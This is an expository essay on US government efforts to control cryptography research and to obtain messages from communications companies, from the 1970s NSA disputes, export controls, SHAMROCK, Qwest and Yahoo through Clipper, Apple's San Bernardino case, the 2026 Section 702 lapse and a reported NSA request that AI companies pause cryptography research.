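That gap mattered in cryptography, where researchers mostly wanted to publish. Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's communications, had little competition at home. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which uses different keys to encrypt and decrypt a message, so people who have never met can communicate secretly. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT produced a practical version, RSA, which later protected much of the internet.

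In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a conference where Hellman's group would present its work. He warned that publishing or presenting such papers could violate arms export law, because the Munitions List included cryptography and foreigners would read the papers. Meyer wrote as a private member of the institute, and the NSA said it had not asked for the letter. Stanford's lawyers thought the university could defend Hellman, a professor, more easily than his students, so he presented their papers. MIT held back copies of the RSA paper for several months, then mailed them to thousands of people who had requested one.

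Two secrecy orders followed in April 1978. One covered a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, and the other a voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and three colleagues in Seattle had developed with their own money. Both sets of inventors went to the press, and Davida's chancellor protested. The government withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had told the White House in May that using the arms-export rules to license cryptographers' publications would violate the First Amendment.

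The NSA could also gain influence over research by funding it. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Adleman that it would not pay for part of a project because the NSA wanted to fund that work itself. Adleman objected because he feared that the funding would let the NSA control publication.

Meanwhile, Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, had begun arguing in public that unrestricted publication could damage national security, and sought talks with universities. In February 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education proposed that authors voluntarily send the NSA their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would promptly say whether it objected, and why. If the author and the agency could not agree, a committee of five would advise them, with two members chosen by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser. The author could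 still publish regardless of the advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would damage research.

Some cryptographers sent in their papers and others ignored the voluntary scheme, so the agency could delay only people who were willing to wait. Compulsory secrecy orders could add little, as a 1987 case showed. At the Army's request, the Patent Office issued an order on a method of proving one's identity without revealing a password, which Shamir and two colleagues had invented at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. The inventors were foreigners working abroad and had already lectured on the method in several countries. The government soon rescinded the order.

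### Export controls on encryption

Export law had more effect, because it applied to products that companies wanted to sell. Through most of the 1990s, an American firm could readily get permission to export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were no longer than about 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a computer testing a million keys a second would try them all in under 13 days. Each additional bit doubles the work, so the same computer would need nearly 2,300 years for a 56-bit key. Firms such as Netscape, which made an early web browser, sold a version with strong encryption in the United States and a weaker one abroad.

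The rules treated the same knowledge differently depending on the medium. In 1994 the State Department told Philip Karn, an engineer, that he could export a textbook containing the source code of several ciphers, but would need a licence for a disk holding the same code. Supporters of Pretty Good Privacy, a free encryption program, later exported it lawfully by printing its source code as books, shipping them to Europe and scanning the pages back into a computer.

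In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The department told him he needed an arms dealer's licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is a language in which programmers express ideas, so requiring a licence before publication amounted to censorship. The government replied that it was regulating what the code did when a computer ran it, whatever ideas the code might also convey. A district judge sided with Bernstein, and in May 1999 an appeals panel did too, by two votes to one.

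The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion in Bernstein's favor when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before any rehearing, although his victory is often described as the end of the controls. From January 2000, firms could export encryption of any strength to most customers after a single technical review, and programmers could put open source code online if they notified the government. In 2003 a judge dismissed what remained of the case, after officials said they would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's research.

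Commercial pressure probably did as much as the courts to loosen the export controls on encryption. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries in 1999, so the controls were costing American firms sales without denying strong encryption to anyone determined to get it. The administration had also tried to allow exports in return for guaranteed government access, notably through the Clipper chip, but failed to persuade either industry or foreign buyers. In October 2000 the government chose a cipher by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, as its new encryption standard.

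The controls kept weak encryption in ordinary products for years, which presumably helped the NSA read foreign traffic. They also made Americans less secure. In 2015, researchers found that many web servers still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick a modern browser into using them.

### Uranium and mathematics

The atomic monopoly worked better mainly because building a bomb requires fissile material as well as knowledge. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, and producing that plutonium required the reactors and chemical plants at Hanford. The government could own, count and guard such plants. It could even release some of the knowledge, as the Army did in August 1945 when it published a general account of the project. Secrecy alone did not stop the Soviet Union, which had spies in the project and built its own plants within four years.

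A cryptographer needs little more than paper and a computer, and a finished algorithm costs nothing to copy. Hardly anyone but the government wanted plutonium in 1946, but by the 1990s banks, shops and software companies needed encryption. Their lobbying gave the government's opponents political influence that Fermi and his colleagues had never had. The law also treated the two technologies differently, because publishing mathematics is speech, while nobody can claim a constitutional right to own plutonium.

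Some mathematical secrets have nevertheless lasted. Clifford Cocks, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out the essentials of RSA in 1973, and the agency did not reveal this until 1997. But the secret stopped being an advantage in 1977, when the MIT group found the same method. IBM had more success with differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers by comparing how small changes in a message alter the encrypted result. Its researchers discovered the technique in the 1970s, and after talks with the NSA the company kept it secret, though nobody compelled it to. Academics did not publish the technique until around 1990. The secret survived because few people knew it, they were willing to keep it, and outsiders took a long time to discover it themselves.

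### The NSA's reported request in 2026

The NSA reportedly sought a similar arrangement with AI companies in 2026. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces the talks to that summer and reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

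Some of this work was public. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of AES, the Belgian cipher that became the American standard. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 30 November the company published papers on a theoretical quantum attack on lattice cryptography, the basis of several "post-quantum" standards designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The attack would need quantum resources far beyond anything available.

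The findings that alarmed the government were different and remain secret. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Eight companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed the faster move the same day (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

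The *New York Times* reported the request itself the next day, citing unnamed people familiar with it. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA had asked both companies some weeks earlier to halt their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small, dedicated team that coordinated closely with the agency. VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, partly because it feared China would steal the results, and that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. On 8 December the NSA disputed these reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

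Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has publicly agreed to either part of the reported request. Their joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, mentions no pause and no NSA-coordinated team, and it describes testing models' cryptographic abilities as a continuing practice. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They also said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and would not publish their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries. They said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, and planned to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027.

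OpenAI may have gone further internally. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told staff to stop using its AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. Faisal dates the instruction to mid-November, around the time of the NSA's reported request, but no published account establishes that one led to the other. But Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads the companies' public remark that "American labs are not the only research labs" as resistance to limits on research.

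The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer whose work in the 1980s laid the foundations for the Israeli method that the Army tried to suppress. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) welcomes coordination between AI companies, security agencies and academics, and accepts that a discovery that threatens systems in use may need to stay private while people repair them. But she distinguishes being careful about disclosure from slowing discovery. People trust a cipher because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument matches what happened in the 1970s well.

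It is less conclusive about a short pause. Suppose an American company could find a serious weakness in January, a foreign rival would find it independently in September, and replacing the affected systems would take until December. A pause might leave defenders unaware of the problem until the rival attacks, whereas continuing the research would give them eight months' warning if nobody stole the finding. If the rival could steal it in February, the research would have brought the danger forward by seven months. Goldwasser's distinction is still the better starting point, because a pause gives defenders nothing specific to repair, but the case for continuing depends heavily on how well the companies can guard their results, as well as on how close their rivals are.

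AI also makes the old contrast with uranium less clear. If finding a weakness takes an advanced model and a lot of computing power, officials can identify the few companies able to do it, much as they could once identify every plant that made plutonium. VandeHei reports that the NSA already examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. But once someone has found the weakness, a thief only needs to copy the result.

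None of the older laws gives the NSA an obvious way to enforce a pause. The rule on restricted data covers atomic energy, and a secrecy order requires a patent application. Export rules may limit what the companies can share with foreigners, but they do not forbid research at home. But the government can decide whom it tells about the findings. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) understands that the experts who know about them have promised secrecy and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke. The government could not use that threat against participants in the 1981 scheme, because they were writing about their own discoveries.

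## Government access to messages through communications companies

An intelligence agency that can break a cipher still needs to get the messages, and the easiest source is usually the company that carries them. Suppose a city has 10,000 telephones and one exchange. Agents who want to listen to every call could tap each line or put one machine in the exchange. The machine is far cheaper, but the telephone company owns the building, so its staff have to let the agents in, or at least keep quiet when they find the machine.

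A communications company has some control over what the state can learn about other people. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls such firms "surveillance intermediaries". When a government asks for access to messages, they can refuse to help, insist on a court order, warn their customers or cooperate in secret. A few have given up a network altogether, as the Norwegian operator Telenor did in Myanmar.

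### Western Union and the telephone companies

Telegraph companies kept copies of their customers' messages, mainly to defend themselves if someone accused them of garbling one. After the presidential election of 1876, in which Rutherford Hayes and Samuel Tilden both claimed victory, committees of Congress sought the telegrams that the parties' agents had sent from the disputed states. Western Union, which carried most of the country's telegrams, refused. When its New Orleans manager declined to produce the copies, the House of Representatives moved to hold him in contempt, and early in 1877 the company complied. The following year the New York *Tribune* published decoded telegrams in which Tilden's associates discussed buying electoral votes.

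Anyone with a contact inside the company could look at the copies on file without a formal demand, and History News Network reports that this happened during the election dispute.

Western Union had little legal protection against demands for telegrams. Many states punished operators who disclosed telegrams, but judges could still order a company to produce them. *Inviolability of Telegraphic Correspondence*, an article in the *American Law Register* of February 1879, argued that telegrams deserved the same protection as letters, which officials could not open to look for crimes. One judge had objected that this would let murderers and swindlers plan in safety. The article answered that the mail already let them do so, because nobody could find criminals' letters without opening far more innocent ones. Courts mostly disagreed with the article. According to *A New Business in the World*, a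 history of the telegraph and the Constitution, they rejected a legal privilege between operators and customers. In 1880, however, Missouri's highest court held that a subpoena had to describe the telegrams it sought, which ruled out blanket demands.

In 1928, AT&T and several other telephone companies filed a Supreme Court brief in *Olmstead v. United States* opposing the government's wiretapping. Federal agents in Seattle had tapped the lines of Roy Olmstead, a former policeman who ran a large bootlegging business. They attached wires in the basement of his office building and in the streets near his associates' homes, and listened for months without a warrant. The companies argued that a telephone system exists to let two people talk as privately as if they were in the same room. They said that someone who taps a line violates the property rights of both callers and of the company.

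The Court ruled for the government by five votes to four. It held that the agents had not entered anyone's home or taken anything physical, so they had not carried out a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. The Court kept this view until 1967. In 1934 Congress offered some protection through section 605 of the Communications Act, which forbade anyone who handled a wire or radio message to disclose it.

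Section 605 did not stop Congress from obtaining people's messages. *New Deal Mass Surveillance* describes how a Senate committee chaired by Hugo Black examined millions of private telegrams in 1935 and 1936, with help from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated the carriers. The committee targeted critics of President Roosevelt's economic programme. A Chicago law firm won an injunction that stopped Western Union from handing over the firm's telegrams, but only because it learned in time that the committee wanted them.

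### Project SHAMROCK

During the Second World War, censorship laws gave military censors access to every international telegram, and the censors passed copies of foreign traffic to Army intelligence. In August 1945, with the war ending, the Army asked the telegraph companies to continue the arrangement voluntarily. The resulting programme, SHAMROCK, lasted until 1975. Most public knowledge of it comes from the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, a 1976 report by senators investigating the intelligence agencies.

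An official at ITT, one of the three main carriers, refused outright. A vice president at Western Union agreed to help unless the attorney general ruled the work illegal. The Army's representatives then returned to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company holding out. Its president agreed, provided that the attorney general found the programme legal. RCA's president was also willing, but wanted to hear from the attorney general first.

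The companies' lawyers all advised against taking part. Army and Navy lawyers had given favourable opinions, but the executives doubted that these would persuade a civilian court. They also feared that the telegraph workers' union would find out and expose them. They wanted an assurance from Tom Clark, the attorney general. The Church Committee found no document showing that he gave it, but he may well have done, because the programme began so quickly. ITT and Western Union were taking part by 1 September and RCA by 9 October. In a letter of March 1946, the Army conceded that Western Union and RCA were in "precarious positions", because nobody had established that the operation was legal.

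The companies asked for more protection in 1947. In December James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, told ITT and RCA that the programme was essential to national security and that they would not face prosecution. He said he was speaking for President Truman, but warned that he could not bind his successors. In June 1948 Forrestal's office asked Congress to relax section 605 so that agencies chosen by the president could obtain foreign governments' messages. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the change, though not unanimously. The Pentagon did not want a debate on the Senate floor, and the bill apparently went no further. Forrestal's successor, Louis Johnson, repeated the assurances in 1949, and the investigators found no sign that the companies ever asked for them again.

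These assurances protected the companies much less than a change in the law would have. Truman's officials could decline to prosecute while they held office, but could not make the disclosure legal or stop a customer from suing. The arrangement was therefore safe only while it stayed secret, and the companies acted accordingly. The Church Committee heard in a public session in November 1975 that the companies had decided at the outset to keep no documents.

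RCA and ITT eventually gave the government almost all their international traffic. At RCA's New York office, Army staff sorted through paper tapes to find foreign messages. Western Union supplied less, mainly the telegrams of certain foreign targets and the traffic to one country. Its employees ran the microfilm camera themselves, and a courier collected the film at about four each morning.

SHAMROCK changed greatly in the early 1960s, when RCA began storing telegrams on magnetic tape. NSA staff borrowed the tapes, copied them and returned them the same day. By 1964 they could search RCA's traffic by computer for telegrams of people on the agency's "watch lists", which came to include Americans active in the civil rights and anti-war movements. In the programme's last two or three years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month, by the agency's estimate.

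The companies do not seem to have known about the watch lists. They had understood that the government wanted only foreign targets' messages, and nobody the investigators interviewed could remember asking whether this was still true. Few employees knew of the programme, and staff in RCA's Washington office thought they were helping the FBI. In 1968 a vice president of Western Union International, by then a separate company, discovered the NSA's microfilm machine in the transmission room. When his colleagues asked the courier what it was for, he said he was from the Department of Defense and did not know. The company kept supplying telegrams until 1972, when its officials discovered the arrangement again and stopped it.

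Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger ended SHAMROCK in May 1975. The NSA said the programme was no longer producing much of value and that the risk of exposure had grown. The Church Committee concluded that SHAMROCK was probably the largest government interception programme ever to affect Americans. The NSA had never obtained a warrant, and the committee thought the programme had apparently violated the Fourth Amendment. The committee was less sure whether it had violated section 605, because Congress had made the wording less clear in 1968, but thought that using telegrams for the watch lists would violate that section.

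Congress responded in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which created a secret court to approve foreign intelligence surveillance inside the United States. The law also protected companies that helped if they had a court order or a written certification from the attorney general that no order was needed.

### Qwest's refusal after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush authorised the NSA to collect some international calls and emails without going to the FISA court. The agency also wanted records showing who had telephoned whom. *USA Today* reported in May 2006 that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had supplied such records, but that Qwest, the main telephone company in 14 western states, had refused. Verizon and BellSouth denied the report, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm that either had contracted to provide records in bulk. The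 evidence about AT&T was stronger. Mark Klein, a retired technician, produced company documents describing equipment in San Francisco that copied internet traffic into a secure room that he said the NSA controlled.

According to *USA Today*'s sources, Qwest's lawyers asked the NSA to take its request to the FISA court. The agency refused because the court might not agree, and it also declined to get a letter from the attorney general. Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive until June 2002, confirmed through his lawyer that he had turned the request down. He said he had asked whether the government had a warrant and learned that it did not have one and did not want to seek one.

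Prosecutors charged Nacchio with insider trading, saying he had sold shares while knowing that Qwest would miss its targets. In his defence, he tried to show that he had expected secret government revenue. In papers that a court unsealed in October 2007, he said he had visited the NSA in February 2001 hoping to win work on Groundbreaker, a large contract to run the agency's computer systems. He said officials also made another request, which censors removed from the documents, and that Qwest thought it would be illegal. Nacchio claimed that the NSA then withheld contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

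James Payne, who had run Qwest's government business, partly supported Nacchio. Payne told investigators that the NSA had made the request and that Nacchio had treated it as a legal problem. He also recalled a feeling inside the company that it might lose work from other agencies if it frustrated the NSA.

But Payne was describing a fear, and no public document shows an official deciding to punish Qwest. Agencies reject bidders for many reasons, and Qwest was heading into an accounting scandal. Nacchio also had a motive to blame the NSA. The judge kept most of the classified material out of the trial, so the jury never tested Nacchio's account before convicting him on 19 of 42 counts in April 2007. A month earlier, the government had chosen Qwest as one of three main suppliers for its civilian telecommunications, which makes lasting punishment across all agencies unlikely.

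The refusal is therefore much better established than the retaliation. The February meeting took place seven months before the attacks, so whatever the NSA asked for then was not part of the programme Bush authorised afterwards. Nacchio may have been right about a lost contract, but the public evidence does not establish it.

### Retroactive immunity

Customers filed dozens of lawsuits against the carriers after newspapers exposed the programme. One federal privacy law sets minimum damages of $1,000 for each person whose records a company unlawfully discloses, so a carrier that had handed over the records of 10 million customers might have owed $10 billion. In July 2006 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the leading case, against AT&T, although the government argued that the lawsuit would expose state secrets.

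Congress ended these cases with the FISA Amendments Act, which Bush signed in July 2008 after votes of 293 to 129 in the House and 69 to 28 in the Senate. The act required a judge to dismiss a lawsuit if the attorney general certified one of several facts. For help given between September 2001 and January 2007, the attorney general could certify that the company had received a written request saying that the president had authorised the work and that officials had determined it was lawful. The judge could check whether substantial evidence supported the certification, but did not have to decide whether the surveillance had been legal. The attorney general could also certify that a company had not helped at all, and could keep the reason for dismissal secret, so a customer could lose without learning whether the carrier had helped. The California judge dismissed the cases in 2009, and an appeals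 court upheld the immunity in 2011.

Immunity from customers' lawsuits changes how a company weighs a request. Suppose a carrier expects to lose a government contract that would earn it $100 million if it refuses. If it complies, its lawyers see a 5% chance that customers will discover the programme and win claims of $10 billion. The expected cost of complying is $500 million, so even a company that cares only about money should refuse. If secrecy lowers the chance to 0.5%, the expected cost falls to $50 million, and complying becomes more profitable than refusing. Immunity reduces the expected cost to zero, however likely discovery is.

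A communications company may refuse a government request for messages on principle or to protect its reputation. But if the programme is secret, customers cannot switch to a rival or ask a court to stop it, and immunity from lawsuits removes the company's legal reason for caution. The FISA Amendments Act of 2008 may also have affected later decisions, since a carrier can now hope that Congress will grant it immunity afterwards. Relying on this without a written request would be unwise, because the act did not protect companies that had helped on an oral request alone.

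### Yahoo's secret challenge

The Protect America Act, a temporary law passed in August 2007, let the government direct companies to help it monitor people it reasonably believed were abroad, without a separate court order for each person. Yahoo, which ran one of the most popular email services, received such directives later that year. It kept them secret, as required, but refused to comply, arguing that they violated its users' Fourth Amendment rights. The government took Yahoo to the FISA court, which ruled against the company in April 2008.

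Yahoo appealed, but the court would not let it delay complying until the appeal was decided. The government asked for fines of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. Yahoo would have owed $26 million after four weeks and another $420 million over the next four. It began complying in May.

The appeals court ruled for the government in August. It accepted that Yahoo could argue on its users' behalf, which mattered because the users did not know about the directives and could not have sued. But it held that the government did not need a warrant for foreign intelligence surveillance of people reasonably believed to be abroad, and that the government's safeguards were adequate. The judges remarked that Yahoo had presented no evidence of actual harm, but such evidence was hard for the company to produce because the government had shown some of its procedures only to the court.

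A censored version of the ruling appeared in January 2009 without Yahoo's name. The company could not publicly identify itself until 2013, so for five years it could not tell customers that it had fought for them, and other providers could not openly cite its example. In 2014 the government released about 1,500 pages of documents from the case.

Yahoo's case shows that courts can still have some role when surveillance is secret. A judge heard the company's objections, which did not happen under SHAMROCK. But Yahoo was the only party opposing the government in court, and it faced growing fines, could not see all the evidence and would gain no public credit for continuing. Most firms would have had good commercial reasons to comply at the start.

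### The case for cooperating

The companies that cooperated had a reasonable case. Those in SHAMROCK told the Church Committee that they had acted purely out of patriotism, and both they and the NSA denied that the companies had received money or favours. In 1945 they were continuing wartime work, and the Army had asked only for foreign governments' telegrams. The 1948 bill would have authorised the programme as they understood it.

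The carriers had firmer assurances after 2001. In October 2007 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that the government had regularly sent them letters stating that the president had authorised the surveillance programme and that the attorney general had found it lawful. The committee thought the companies had acted in good faith and should not be ruined by lawsuits in which state secrecy prevented them from producing the letters. A telephone company cannot judge whether a classified threat is real, and a delay after an attack could be dangerous. Appeals judges had also suggested in 2002 that the president had some power of his own to conduct foreign intelligence surveillance without warrants.

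Still, it is hard to call the programme after 2001 clearly lawful. FISA set out how the government was to conduct this kind of surveillance, and Bush bypassed it. Under Justice Jackson's opinion in the steel seizure case, a president's legal position is weakest when he acts against a decision of Congress. One of the letters, covering less than 60 days in 2004, also said that the White House counsel, rather than the attorney general, had found the programme lawful, which a careful lawyer could have read as a warning. Justice Department officials had by then concluded that part of the programme lacked a legal basis.

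Patriotism and good faith are good reasons for a company to help in an emergency, and perhaps for limiting its liability to customers afterwards, but they do not explain why the telegraph companies never checked in almost thirty years what the government was doing with the telegrams. Qwest's request for a court order was a better response because it left the national security decision with the state but called for approval from someone outside the NSA.

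### Compelled help in late 2026

The FISA Amendments Act also created Section 702, which replaced the temporary law that Yahoo had challenged. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the FISA court approves the government's general procedures for up to a year, and officials can then direct providers to help monitor foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. The government also collects the messages of Americans who write to those targets, and the FBI can search these without a warrant. It made 7,413 such searches for Americans' data in 2025, up from 5,518 in 2024 but down from 119,383 in 2022.

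Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026. By April, lawmakers had postponed the deadline twice because they could not agree on privacy protections for Americans (Washington Times, 2026). On 11 June, the House failed to pass another short extension (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). The government says over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing depends on information collected under Section 702 (Michigan Public, 2026).

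Despite the lapse, companies must still comply with existing directives until those directives expire. The FISA court reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March, and *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives 17 March 2027 as the last day. Until then a provider can challenge a directive in the FISA court, but the court can order it to comply and hold it in contempt if it refuses. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that wants tighter limits on the programme, puts the fines at $250,000 a day or more. Providers that comply keep their immunity. The FISA court had already enforced directives against Yahoo after the law behind them expired, and Congress has since made it clearer that directives can outlast the law.

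In early December, it was unclear whether Congress would restore Section 702. Some members of both parties wanted to do so through the annual defence bill before the new Congress met. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, notes that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. The main proposed reform would require officials to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' messages. This would give courts a larger role, but only after a company had handed over the messages, so it would give the company no new reason to refuse. A Senate bill, S. 3893, would also reduce the number of firms that have to help by narrowing the definition of providers the government can compel, which Congress widened in 2024.

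If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need an individual FISA court order for each target after March, and must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Providers would still have to obey those orders. But in June two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. The Congressional Research Service describes the order as authorising surveillance that the lapsed law had covered. If officials then asked companies for help on the president's authority alone, the companies would have to decide, much as Qwest did in 2001, whether a letter from the government was enough, with no directive compelling them and no certainty that Congress would protect them later.

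An order also yields only what a company has. A 1994 law requires telephone carriers to design their networks so that police can tap them, but an email or messaging company may be unable to read what it carries. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* gives the example of Signal, an encrypted messaging service that received a grand jury subpoena in an unrelated criminal case in October 2026. Signal handed over the only information it had, which was the date someone created the account and the date it last connected.

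## Encryption and government demands on product design

Signal had only two dates to hand over because it had designed its service so that the keys that decrypt messages are on users' phones and the company has no copies.

Suppose a firm stores customers' photographs, and a court orders it to produce one customer's album. If the firm keeps the encryption keys, its staff can quickly provide a readable copy. If the keys exist only on customers' phones, the staff can comply fully and the police will still receive a file they cannot read. The court has the same power over the firm in both cases, and heavier fines would not help. The firm's engineers decided the outcome when they chose where to store the keys, perhaps years before the crime.

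The police can still try to break into the customer's own phone. Otherwise, the government has to make the firm change its product. This is a bigger demand than the ones Yahoo and the telegraph companies faced, because it can affect all of the firm's million customers. The firm may also have to make the change before anyone knows whom the police will want to investigate.

### Wiretaps on digital telephone networks

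For most of the twentieth century, American police tapped a telephone by attaching wires to its line. By the early 1990s this often failed. If a suspect forwarded calls to another number, for example, the calls never reached the tapped line. The FBI gave Congress a list of 183 cases in which newer technology had hindered a federal, state or local investigation. The most common problem was that a mobile network could handle only a few taps at once.

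Congress responded in October 1994 with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). The act required every telephone carrier to be able to pick out one subscriber's calls as they happened, along with the numbers involved, and send both to an agency's premises without alerting the subscriber or exposing other people's calls. The industry wrote the technical standards, and the act did not let officials dictate or veto the design of a particular switch. Congress authorised $500 million to modify older equipment. A carrier employee had to switch on each tap made inside the carrier's exchanges, so agents could not search the traffic by themselves, as the NSA had done with RCA's tapes.

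Congress exempted private networks and "information services", which included email. A carrier has to decrypt a customer's call only if it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it, so a carrier can sell encrypted calls, keep no keys and still comply with the law. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the act to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary network, but messaging services such as Signal remain outside it.

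### The Clipper chip

The Clinton administration tried to deal with encrypted calls separately. In 1992 AT&T had announced a device that would scramble ordinary telephone calls, and officials feared that criminals would buy it. In April 1993 the White House proposed that such devices use a government-designed chip called Clipper. The chip's NSA cipher was much stronger than the encryption that American firms could then readily export, but the government would be able to decrypt any call made with it.

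The Clipper chip would give the government access to encrypted communications through key escrow, in which a third party holds copies of encryption keys. Each chip had a serial number and its own 80-bit secret key. When the chip was programmed, officials split a copy of that key into two parts. With a four-bit key of 1011, for example, they might pick 0110 at random as the first part. They would then write the second part by putting a 1 wherever the key and the first part differ and a 0 elsewhere, which gives 1101. Comparing the two parts in the same way recovers 1011, but either part alone reveals nothing about the key, because all 16 possible keys are still equally likely. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department, would hold one part, and an office in the Treasury would hold the other.

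For each call, the callers' devices agreed on a new key. Each chip also transmitted a small packet containing its serial number and a copy of the call's key, locked with the chip's own secret key. Agents with authority for a wiretap would record the call and use a key common to all Clipper chips to read the serial number. They would then certify their authority to the two custodians, collect both parts of that chip's secret key, and combine them to unlock the call's key and listen.

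*From Clipper Chips to Claude* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a plan to put the Clipper chip in all telecommunications equipment, but the standard the government adopted in February 1994 was voluntary. Officials hoped government purchases would make the chip cheap and common. They expected some criminals to use it too, since people often buy whatever is in the shops.

Privacy groups gathered tens of thousands of signatures against Clipper. They pointed out that both custodians of the keys belonged to the executive branch, as did many of the investigators who would request them. Cryptographers disliked having to trust a cipher that the NSA kept secret. Software companies did not want to add a special chip to products that worked without one, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys were held by the U.S. government. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T,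 found a fundamental flaw in the escrow mechanism.

By 1996 Clipper had effectively failed, although no court had ruled against it. It depended on customers choosing a product that was worse for them than its competitors, and very few apart from the government bought it. The administration later offered looser export rules in return for other forms of key recovery, with little more success. CALEA lasted because Congress had made it compulsory for carriers and because it preserved access that police had long had.

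### Apple and the FBI

Until 2014 Apple could copy much of the data from a locked iPhone, and it often did so when police sent one with a warrant. That September it released iOS 8, an operating system that prevented such copying by making the encryption key depend on the user's passcode.

On 2 December 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and Tashfeen Malik killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a gunfight with police. The FBI found an iPhone that Farook's employer, the county, had issued to him. The county agreed to a search, and Apple handed over backups from its servers, but the latest was about six weeks old, so the FBI wanted the data on the phone itself.

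The FBI could not simply guess the iPhone's passcode, because the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses, it imposed growing delays between attempts, and someone had to type in each guess by hand. On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge, Sheri Pym, ordered Apple to help the FBI by writing a special version of the operating system that would not erase the data, would add no delays and would accept guesses from a computer. The FBI would do the guessing. An iPhone takes about 80 milliseconds to check a passcode, so the FBI could have found a short one easily.

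| Passcode | Possible codes | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 10,000 | 13 minutes |
| 6 digits | 1 million | 22 hours |
| 6 lowercase letters or digits | 2.2 billion | 5.5 years |

Nobody else could readily write this software, because an iPhone accepts an operating system only if it has Apple's digital signature. Apple had given up the key to its customers' data but still controlled what software their phones would run, and the government wanted to use that control.

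The order let Apple restrict the software to Farook's phone and keep it on company premises. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. Tim Cook, its chief executive, refused, arguing in an open letter that the software would set a precedent and that nobody could reliably contain it once it existed. His fear of a precedent was reasonable, because other police forces already had phones they wanted Apple to unlock.

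The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction. The main precedent was *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977). FBI agents investigating illegal gambling had wanted to record the numbers that suspects dialled, and the telephone company had refused to lend them the spare lines they needed to do it discreetly. The Supreme Court ruled for the government on this point by five votes to four, after considering three factors. The company was not too far removed from the investigation, because the suspects were using its lines. Helping would not be an unreasonable burden, because the company regularly used such recording devices itself and the government would pay. The agents needed the company's help, because they had no other practical way to do the job. The Court also thought the order was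 consistent with Congress's intent.

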